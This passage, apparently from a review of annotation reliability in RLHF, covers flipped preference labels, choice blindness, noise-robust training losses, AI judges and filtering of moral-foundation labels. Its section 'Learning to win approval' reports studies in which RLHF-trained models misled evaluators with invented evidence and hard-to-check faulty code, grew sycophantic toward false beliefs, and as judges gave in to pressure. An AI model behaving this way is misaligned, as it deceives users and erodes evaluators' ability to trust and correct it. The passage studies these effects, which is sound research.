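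The reply is weaker for PRISM. The researchers point out that the inconsistent scores for greetings and thanks were all non-attitudes, while those on questions of value were mostly constructed preferences. They argue that inattention would not produce this pattern. But they used the type of content to help decide the category, so their method partly created the pattern. Greetings are also the kind of item people might rate without looking.

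A second objection is that developers could handle unstable answers with a better statistical model of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic, but answer that standard models assume random noise that averages out, whereas some of these effects depend on wording or on the design of the task. A richer model could include such effects, and behavioural science could suggest which ones.

Even a richer model would need the right data, as a small retest shows. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, the figure was 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

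At least two quite different explanations fit the overall figure. People might have a preference about every pair but choose the wrong reply one time in five. Their two answers would then agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Or they might have a firm preference about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest, which gives

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Asking a third time would not help tell the two explanations apart, because all three answers would agree 52% of the time under either one. With four answers, the figures would be 41% under the first and 44% under the second, so it would still take a lot of data to distinguish them. The lower agreement rate for slight preferences suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right, but people may also make more mistakes when two replies are close.

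Collecting several answers to the same question will reveal what people prefer if they merely make mistakes, but not if they have no preference. Random labels from people with no preference may do less damage to a reward model than it seems, because with enough of them the model would score the two replies about equally, which reflects people's indifference. Wording that sways most annotators the same way, as the reactor prompts may have done, is more dangerous, because a model learns its effect like any other shared error.

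Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that RLHF works well in practice. They accept that unstable ratings may do little harm in ordinary use, or that models may learn the right patterns despite them. But they add that the ratings used to test models may have the same faults as those used to train them.

### Stable answers to the wrong question

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose a student annotator takes "appropriate" to mean "polite" and approves a reply that offers condolences but ignores a hint of suicidal thinking. She would approve it again next week for the same reason, and so get a perfect score for consistency.

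Ghafouri and colleagues recognise this limit and call consistency necessary but not sufficient. Their example is "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could apply their own meaning consistently over time. If a developer mistook their disagreement for a difference in values, it might build each of them a personalised chatbot when a clearer question would have been enough.

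To find such misunderstandings, the researchers recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the question and using a statistical method called differential item functioning, which looks for items that otherwise comparable groups answer differently. If two groups of students were equally strict overall, but one approved far more of the replies that were courteous though careless, the groups would probably be reading "appropriate" differently. Because the method compares groups, it would miss a misunderstanding that everyone shared.

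Consistency is also probably not always necessary. Suppose a student approves the reply on Monday, learns on Wednesday how grieving people sometimes express suicidal thoughts, and rejects it on Friday. The change improves her label. Repeated items can be useful in an audit, but a developer who used them to remove every annotator who changed an answer would drop this student and keep those who missed the hint both times.

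## Reward models trained on wrong preference labels

A student annotator might prefer one reply on Monday and the other on Friday, but most preference pairs get a single label, so the dataset usually records only one of those choices. Researchers call a label *flipped* if it marks the worse reply as the better one. A flipped label may come from a slip, a hurried reading, a random choice between two similar replies, or a software fault.

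### What flipped labels do to the scores

If a Bradley–Terry reward model scores reply A *d* points higher than reply B, it predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Training reduces the average of −log P over all the pairs, where P is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the reply recorded as the winner.

Suppose the grieving user hints at suicidal thinking. Reply A asks her about it, while reply B only comforts her. If well-informed annotators choose A 90% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores A higher than B by log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, A's share of the choices falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and its lead falls to log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The table also shows a closer pair, in which 60% of annotators prefer A.

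| Labels flipped | Clear pair: share choosing A | Clear pair: A's lead | Close pair: share choosing A | Close pair: A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels shrinks A's lead but never reverses it. With unlimited data, the flips would therefore not change the model's accuracy, which is the share of test pairs where it scores the better reply higher. Real datasets are limited, and chance variation can easily hide a lead of 0.16.

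A flipped label has a large effect when the reward model is already confident. If the model scores response A two points above response B, a correct label moves the scores in proportion to 0.12, the probability the model gave to B being preferred, while a flipped label moves them in proportion to 0.88. One flipped label therefore cancels about seven correct ones.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets. Reward models trained with 30% of labels flipped kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, much as in the table. The loss is larger when measured against random guessing, which is right 50% of the time. A model that drops from 70% to 63% keeps nine-tenths of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

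### Fifty people and 200 swapped replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if someone reversed their choice. Psychologists use the term *choice blindness* for the failure to notice such a reversal. In a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed only about 13% of reversals as they happened.

Fifty people from Prolific each read 20 short conversations and picked the better of two replies in each. The conversations came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's large public collection of preference pairs. For ten of the 20, the next page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the person to justify the choice. In four of these ten cases, the reply shown was the one the person had just rejected. The page did not show the other reply, so people had to rely on memory.

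The 50 people pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 people missed all four of theirs. One person compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose one about the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote in the justification that they had not selected that reply. Of the 200 justifications, 69 gave reasons that matched the reply the person had chosen, 42 matched the swapped reply, and 71 were too vague to match either. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have taken it for a fault in the website.

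The swaps also came after the choices, so they made none of the original labels wrong. The experiment does not estimate how many preference labels are flipped, but it does suggest that asking annotators to confirm or explain a recorded preference is a poor way to catch faults in the record. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

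Wu also found that participants' original choices matched HH-RLHF's labels on just 56.1% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the mismatches may be differences of taste.

### Flipping labels on purpose

For the second part of the study, Wu flipped labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models on the results, using DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion). Wu tested both on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs. No annotators took part, so these experiments show how models respond to wrong labels, not how often people give them.

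The reward margin, Wu's term for the preferred reply's average lead, fell by half when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. These are estimates from a curve fitted to results at 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. A model that matched the proportions of labels exactly would lose half its margin by 25% at the latest, so the larger model was more resistant to flipped labels than such a model would be.

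Flipped preference labels do harm because they shrink some of the reward model's margins between responses more than others and make the smallest ones hard to distinguish from chance variation. If they instead halved every margin, a developer could get the same chatbot by halving the penalty that keeps RLHF from changing it too much.

Accuracy fell only slightly at the lower flip rates. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%. However, the published figures imply that this model started at only about 66%, so a loss of 4.5 points is more than a quarter of its margin over chance. With 10% of labels flipped, the model changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. Most of those changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, and some would probably have happened if Wu had retrained the model on the original labels.

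Wu then flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping labels on the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping them on the least clear ones nearly destroyed it in both models. The smaller model changed its choice on 23% of test pairs when the clearest pairs were flipped and on 40% when the least clear were, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random.

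Wu's explanation is that much of what a reward model learns comes from close calls. The formula partly supports this, since a correct label moves the scores about a tenth as much when the better reply already leads by 3 points as when it leads by 0.2. Once a model scores polite replies well above insults, more examples of that kind add little, and it learns finer distinctions from pairs of polite replies. If someone reverses every label on those pairs, no correct labels remain to offset the wrong ones. Random flips would leave 70% of the labels correct on every kind of pair.

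But a wrong label on a clear pair moves the scores the most, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the model still worked with 30% of the clear pairs mislabelled. Perhaps the remaining pairs were enough to teach the obvious distinctions. This is hard to check because Wu does not explain how the margins used to sort the pairs were calculated.

Annotators are probably least reliable on close calls, as the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested. But someone who can't tell two replies apart and guesses will label about half of such pairs correctly, whereas Wu reversed them all. Wu's simulation is closer to an error that annotators share. If most students prefer a comforting reply to one that asks about suicide, they will reverse nearly every label on pairs of that kind.

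As the labels got worse, the reward models favoured longer replies more strongly. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the scores had shrunk towards zero, and a rank correlation, which uses only their order, was 0.39. Labels contain no information about which replies people like when half are flipped at random, so the preference for length must then come from somewhere other than the annotators, presumably the model's earlier training.

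To test whether worse scores lead to worse replies, Wu used *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. A small Google model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. Wu selected among them using reward models trained on flipped labels, then graded the selected replies using a model trained on the original labels. Selecting with a reward model trained on the original labels raised the grade by 0.335 points. This gain shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%.

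Even so, every reward model's own score for the chosen reply kept rising with N. This would happen with random scores too, since the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who watched only that score would think the replies were steadily improving. The test can't show the effect of mistakes already in HH-RLHF, because the grader was trained on the same labels.

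### Six sources of unreliable labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for existing problems in HH-RLHF by comparing its labels with the scores of eight leading reward models. On 7.1% of pairs, none of the eight agreed with the annotator, and on another 18.7% only one to three did.

Three people then judged 160 of the pairs and explained their answers. They could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", options the original annotators did not have. The researchers used the explanations to sort three sets of problem pairs by cause. The first set contains pairs whose original label conflicted with the scores of all eight reward models and the judgments of most of the new annotators.

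| Cause | Original label rejected | Both replies bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both replies false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original annotator clearly made a mistake by preferring a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. Other comparisons may have no right answer, such as which of two replies that help a user cheat in an exam is less harmful. If annotators have to choose anyway, their choice is recorded as a preference, and a reward model learns from whatever incidental difference decided it.

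Yeh and colleagues handled each cause differently. They flipped every label that all eight reward models rejected, deleted the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label, and kept the rest, including most of the subjective ones. A language model trained on the cleaned data beat or tied with one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the labels, and the cleaning had removed or changed many of the difficult ones.

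This method can correct labelling mistakes that a good reward model easily detects. It could also overwrite an annotator's correct label if all eight models share a bias, such as the one Mire and colleagues found against replies translated into African American English.

### Losses that allow for flips

Instead of changing labels, a developer can change the training formula. If the chance of a flip is ε and the true probability that people prefer the recorded winner is *p*, the label should appear with probability

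(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Training on this expression lets the model learn *p* instead of the diluted proportion. For the clear pair, an ε of 0.2 turns the observed 74% back into 90%. Many methods use one ε for the whole dataset, which suits random slips but can misrepresent honest disagreement. If two-thirds of careful annotators prefer a frank reply and the developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected figure is 78%, which makes the minority look smaller than it is.

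In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate ε for each pair of replies, the probability that its label is flipped. A small model predicts ε from the replies' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the language model itself would score them. They use these estimates in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If ε exceeds 0.5, training can push the language model towards the reply that the annotator rejected.

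The table shows accuracy on UltraFeedback for a language model with one billion parameters.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| One flip rate for all pairs (rDPO) | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| A flip rate for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

A program made the flips behind the striking results at 20% and 40%. It computed a flip probability from features of each pair and flipped every pair above a cut-off. These probabilities closely tracked the length of the replies, and Xu and colleagues' method also used length, so it had a good chance of discovering the rule. The first column is better evidence about natural errors. There the new method improved accuracy, but in head-to-head comparisons with the starting model its replies had a win rate of 66.9%, no better than the 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

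The labels alone cannot separate the error rate ε from the true preference rate *p*. If 74% of labels favour a comforting reply, the true preference rate may be 74% with every label correct, or it may be 90% with 20% of the labels flipped. Xu and colleagues rely on the language model to learn general patterns before it memorises errors, and they prove that their estimates converge only if the model already predicts true preferences correctly. That reliance may not hold for human errors, because in Merdjanovska and colleagues' experiments on news sentences, the model learned human mistakes from the beginning.

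### Using comparisons to repair examples

Developers usually train a chatbot on replies written by people before they collect preferences. These example replies can be poor too. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied what happens when both the examples and the preference comparisons are unreliable. Most of its experiments used small language models in place of unreliable people.

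Language models trained on flawed examples produced better outputs than those examples, but further training with DPO on unreliable comparisons added little or nothing. When the penalty for changing the model was weak, the model learned the errors in the comparisons, and when it was strong, the model couldn't change enough to undo what it had learned from the bad examples. DPO worked well when the comparisons were always correct.

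Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the examples:

1. Split the example replies into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new replies to the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask an annotator to compare each new reply with the existing one.
4. Replace an existing reply if the annotator prefers the new one, up to a limit of, say, 15% per round.
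5. Train a fresh model on the improved examples, and repeat.

Starting afresh each round allows large changes without building on an earlier model's errors. The examples should improve as long as annotators pick the better reply more than half the time. This method beat DPO on mathematics, database programming and safe replies to instructions. Replacing examples without asking annotators made the models worse.

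The researchers then tried it with hurried workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 replies and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", described an unmapped wood. Another later replaced this with a model's correct account of the machine learning method. Over two rounds, refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter model faster than DPO did, with GPT-4o again judging the replies. The results suggested that the comparisons were fairly easy even in a hurry, so the experiment is better evidence about rushed writing than about people who can't judge what they are comparing.

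The three cases from the student example show how differently these remedies work.

| Remedy | A student hits the wrong button | All the students miss a hint of suicidal thinking | Students differ over frankness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flip rate for all pairs | Corrects for it on average | Learns the error | Exaggerates the majority |
| A flip rate for each pair | Corrects it if slips follow a pattern it can detect | Helps only if the language model already favours the better reply | May treat the minority as flipped |
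| Committee of reward models | Flips the label if all eight reject it | Helps only if the reward models score the better reply higher | Mostly keeps the labels |
| Iterative refinement | Later comparisons can replace a bad example | May replace a good example with a bad one | Follows whoever makes the comparison |

### Replacing annotators with AI judges

A developer who finds people too unreliable might have language models choose between replies instead. Wu gave fifteen models a version of the swap test. Each model chose between two replies and gave its reasons, and in the next message Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other reply. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

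The models had an advantage over the people because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only the letter of their choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false attribution.

Pressure was much more effective. When the next message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a judge that has to defend its verdict in conversation. In ordinary labelling, though, nobody argues with the judge, and a developer can record its first choice. The fifteen models included some small or older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and newer ones may behave differently.

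An LLM judge's first choice can also be unreliable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that strong judges agree with people's preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, but that agreement depends on the task and the people's expertise. Judges can favour a reply because of its position, a bias that developers can reduce by showing each pair in both orders. Judges also tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. Repeating the question doesn't reveal whether a judge is right. One study found two small judges whose answers were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

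AI judges can remove some of the random errors human annotators make when they get tired or press the wrong button, but errors that the judges share are a greater concern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models that found larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across companies. This helps explain why the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* could be worth only about two independent ones. Panels of smaller judges from different companies can still reduce bias, and one such panel matched human ratings better than a single large judge did.

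Developers usually check AI judges against human labels, so mistakes in those labels affect the check too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that if people had no real opinion about some items, a judge's agreement with them on those items means little. An AI judge that matched the students perfectly would miss the same hints they do. Testing it on pairs labelled by a clinician would be more useful, if many of them had a kinder-sounding reply that was worse.

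### Learning to win approval

RLHF changes the replies that people evaluate. If evaluators tend to approve confident answers, training may lead the model to answer confidently whether or not it is correct, and the evaluators may then make more mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests themselves.

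After training, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The table shows results before and after RLHF.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
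| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose after RLHF, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators put in no less effort, using the full three minutes for stories both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer on the programs written after it. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

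In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the language model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the story. In those cases neither model could tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, so training could reward little except persuasiveness. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

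Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test fixes for the other two settings.

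Given the critique, the original results are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but the evaluators did approve more wrong answers. The flawed setup also resembles a real danger of non-expert labelling. A student labeller who misses a hint of suicidal thinking can reward a reply only for what she does notice, because she lacks information needed to judge it, just as the reward model lacked the story.

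Other evidence suggests that approval and honesty can diverge. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 80% of replies received the top rating after RLHF, an increase of 48%. On a test called Marketplace, it also found more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that light RLHF makes a chatbot agree with a user's false belief more often if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.3 points higher than every correcting one. With a penalty of strength 0.2, RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.3/0.2), or about 4.5, and the chatbot then agrees 53% of the time.

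Annotators can favour agreement in most pairs without teaching the reward model to favour it on average. If they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, because that reply is absurd, its average lead in log-odds over the ten pairs is slightly below zero. A few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences, provided the annotators recognise the absurdity.

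Shapira and colleagues also took many prompts containing a false belief, had a language model write 64 replies agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it for each prompt, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. On these prompts, best-of-N selection made agreement more common as N grew, while on the others it made correction more common. The researchers did not examine the annotators whose labels had trained the reward models, so some of the high scores for agreement may come from gaps in the models' factual knowledge rather than from the labels.

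Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are common, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be worst when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies, since that person holds the mistaken belief. They have not tested this, but it suggests having someone else label the replies, preferably someone who knows the subject.

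A developer can also subtract points from replies that agree with a false belief. In the example above, subtracting 0.3 points would keep agreement at 20%. The developer needs a program that reliably detects such agreement, even when a reply only hints at it. If the program makes consistent mistakes, RLHF can teach the chatbot to exploit them.

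## Moral labels from trained undergraduates and the removal of noisy ones

A developer can delete doubtful labels instead of correcting them or allowing for them in training. Researchers have tried this on collections of text labelled for moral content. Many of the annotators had far more training than most crowd workers get, but they still often disagreed.

### Twenty-seven undergraduates and 16,123 comments

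Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, originally sorted people's moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each has an opposite, such as harm for care and degradation for purity. A later version splits fairness into equality, the concern that people should end up with similar outcomes, and proportionality, the concern that they should get what they deserve. Annotators label which of these concerns a writer expresses, whether or not the annotators share them.

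In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) applied the later version to 16,123 comments about US politics, French politics and everyday life. Their guide includes a tweet whose writer finds it "absolutely disgusting" how shops exploit a storm to sell goods. The guide labels the tweet as purity because the writer expresses disgust. But it also lists "exploit" as a typical word for violations of care, so an annotator could defend labelling the tweet as care too.

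The project began with 27 undergraduate research assistants, who spent two months on lectures, reading, discussion and practice labelling. The researchers then chose five of them to label the rest of the comments. At least three of the five labelled each comment and recorded how confident they were.

Training could not make up for missing context. Annotators saw each comment without the post it answered, even on a forum where people judge the behaviour described in the post. The guide gives the example of a writer who calls everything happening with abortion "reprehensible". The writer's concern might be equality if they support civil rights, or purity if they are a conservative Christian. Annotators had to infer the concern and could mark their confidence as low.

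Annotators' agreement was mostly low when measured by Fleiss' kappa. Trager and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of moral language, since kappa tends to be low when almost every answer is "no". By majority vote, for example, only 2% of the comments express purity. A version of kappa that adjusts for rarity gave medium to high agreement.

However, the adjusted figure can overstate how well annotators agree. For a yes-or-no label, it is twice the share of items on which two annotators agree, minus one. Suppose two annotators each tick purity on 2% of comments, and both tick it on 0.8%. They agree on 97.6% of comments, which gives an adjusted figure of 0.95 and an ordinary kappa of 0.39. But when one ticks purity, the other does so only 40% of the time. As with the Chicago students and aggression, nearly all the agreement is on items where neither annotator applied the label.

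Trager and colleagues warn that trying to maximise agreement between annotators risks "suppressing the natural variability of moral sentiment", and they encouraged annotators not to ignore their own beliefs just to match others. But they chose the five main annotators partly for how well they agreed with the rest, which may have removed some of the variation they wanted to keep. The annotators leaned liberal and came from wealthier families than the average American. The researchers published each annotator's politics, religion, income and answers to a moral questionnaire, without names, so that others could study how these affect the labels.

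### Entropy and silhouette

In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022), Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues looked for noisy labels in the Reddit comments and two other collections. One contained about 35,000 tweets labelled by trained annotators. The other contained news articles in which 557 crowd workers had highlighted passages expressing a moral concern.

Their first measure, *entropy*, describes how widely the labels for one item are spread. If P is the share of the item's labels that went to a particular category, then

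entropy = −Σ P log P,

where the sum runs over all the categories that received a label. The table uses logarithms to base 2.

| Labels from five annotators | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | −1 × log 1 | 0 |
| 4–1 | −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 | 0.97 |
| All five choose the same two categories | −0.5 log 0.5 − 0.5 log 0.5 | 1 |

The last row is possible because annotators could choose several categories for a tweet. If five annotators all choose both harm and cheating, they agree completely, but the entropy is slightly higher than if they had split 3–2 between two categories. If all five choose the same single wrong category, the entropy is zero, so a filter that removes high-entropy items would keep the tweet.

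Annotators disagreed for different reasons about three of the high-entropy tweets that Mokhberian and colleagues discuss. The tweets come from the protests over Freddie Gray, a Black man who died in 2015 after an injury in police custody in Baltimore. One, which reports that police beat him while he was unarmed, received six different labels, and the researchers think it expresses several concerns. Another consists of the slogan "no justice, no peace", and the researchers think two of its labels, "degradation" and "non-moral", are wrong. The third celebrates the arrest of six officers, and the researchers think its labels depended on whether annotators supported the police. Removing high-entropy items would delete all three tweets.

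The second measure, the *silhouette coefficient*, applies to one annotator's label. A language model first turns the texts into numbers, with similar texts close together. Let *a* be the average distance from a text to the other texts with the same label. For each other label, the researchers also calculate the average distance to the texts that have it, and *b* is the smallest of these averages. Then

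silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Suppose an annotator labels a comment "degradation". The comment's average distance is 1.2 from other comments with that label and 0.8 from comments labelled "authority", the nearest alternative. The label's silhouette score is (0.8 − 1.2) / 1.2 = −0.33, so a filter might delete it. If a second annotator had labelled the same comment "authority", that label would score +0.33 and probably stay. Unlike the entropy filter, this one can remove a doubtful label without losing the whole item.

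Correct labels can also be unusual for the kind of text they describe. In the student example, the replies that miss a hint of suicidal thinking read much like appropriate replies. If one student noticed the hint, her label would probably have a lower silhouette than the other students' mistaken labels.

### What the filters removed

Mokhberian and colleagues deleted increasing shares of each collection, starting with either the highest-entropy items or the lowest-silhouette labels. For comparison, they also deleted equal shares at random. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict the majority label for each text.

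Deleting low-silhouette labels improved accuracy and F1 on all three collections. Deleting high-entropy items clearly helped on the tweets, helped slightly at most on the Reddit comments, and did not help on the news articles. Random deletion never helped. The researchers plotted the gains but did not state their exact size.

Entropy failed on the news labels because of how workers made them. Each worker looked for one assigned foundation per article. Two workers with different assignments could highlight the same sentence and appear to disagree, although neither could have chosen the other's label. A sentence that only one worker highlighted had an entropy of zero, even if the highlight was a mistake.

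### Cleaner labels or an easier test?

The researchers filtered each collection before splitting it into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The filters therefore removed doubtful items and labels from the test set as well, so every score after filtering comes from a different and probably easier test.

Suppose a test has 700 items on which annotators agree and 300 on which they don't. A classifier gets 90% of the first group right and 50% of the second, or 78% overall. If someone deletes 200 of the contested items, the same classifier scores 85%. Deleting 200 items at random would leave its score at about 78%. The comparison with random deletion shows that the gains did not come just from having less data, but not that they came from better training.

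Classifiers tend to struggle with items that people disagree about. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a study with 100 labels per item, in which models were almost perfect where people agreed and no better than chance where they didn't. But deleting contested items may waste useful training data. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports that tweets with low agreement still helped train detectors of offensive language, and that their labels were not random.

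Some of the gain may come from removing ties. When two labels had equally many votes, Mokhberian and colleagues picked one at random as the majority label, and a classifier can't predict a random choice. Deleting tied items removes this noise, but the resulting gain doesn't show that any annotator was wrong.

The silhouette filter could also leave labels that are easier to predict but no more accurate. It removes labels that don't fit the text according to one language model, and the experiment then measures how well another language model can predict the rest.

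The researchers also found that after filtering, RoBERTa gave the recorded labels a higher probability during training. Earlier work had linked low probabilities to wrong labels, so the researchers took this as a sign that fewer wrong labels remained. But a label can also get a low probability because the text is ambiguous, and removing ambiguous texts would also raise the probabilities.

A fairer experiment would filter only the training data and test every classifier on the same unfiltered items. If filtering still improved the results, it would at least have helped the classifier predict the majority's labels. The researchers would also need reference labels to find out whether filtering had made the labels more accurate.

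### Plain mistakes and lost views

One argument for filtering is that some of the deleted labels are surely mistakes. It is hard to see how "no justice, no peace" could be non-moral, and deleting that label does not exclude anyone's values. There is some support for this in the Reddit project's guide, which changes the label of a similar tweet, one sharing a CNN report that quotes the slogan, from "non-moral" to "proportionality".

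Even this correction depends on the guide's rule that annotators treat a shared tweet as an endorsement. Someone who shares a news report isn't necessarily making a moral claim, so without the rule, "non-moral" would be a reasonable label for the CNN tweet.

A filter can't remove only plain mistakes. Suppose one in five annotators sees a moral concern in certain posts. If a developer randomly assigned five annotators to each post and kept only unanimous items, about 67% of those posts would disappear. Nearly all of the remaining posts would have been labelled only by annotators in the majority, so the dataset would record the majority's view as if everyone shared it.

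Mokhberian and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest either deleting labels in proportions that keep the demographic groups balanced or making it a priority to keep labels from minorities. To do either, the developer must know who the annotators were and decide whether minority views deserve that protection.

Developers can also check what a filter has removed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) dropped 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts had labelled responsibility or blame differently, then compared the collection before and after. The mix of question types stayed much the same, but the frequencies of the labels changed.

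*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) keeps dissenting labels instead of filtering them out, counting a foundation as present in a tweet or Reddit comment if at least one annotator chose it. If one annotator labelled a comment "purity" and two labelled it "non-moral", this rule would count the comment as expressing purity, a majority vote would count it as non-moral, and a strict entropy filter would delete it.

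### Modelling annotators and recording who they were

In later work, some of the same researchers kept the dissenting labels. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict each annotator's own answers about offensive or ironic posts. A model trained on majority labels was less accurate for the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority than for everyone else, by 0.14 to 0.20 depending on the dataset. The new model narrowed the gap to between 0.05 and 0.12. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't separate honest disagreement from careless labelling, and a person who clicked at random could easily be in that quarter.

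*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) applied a similar approach to the moral labels for tweets. A standard model that ignored who gave each label scored an average F1 of 62.6 when predicting the 23 annotators' individual labels. Adding three numbers per annotator for each moral foundation, to represent how readily that person saw a virtue, a vice or neither, raised the score to 66.8. A more detailed model of each annotator reached 72.8.

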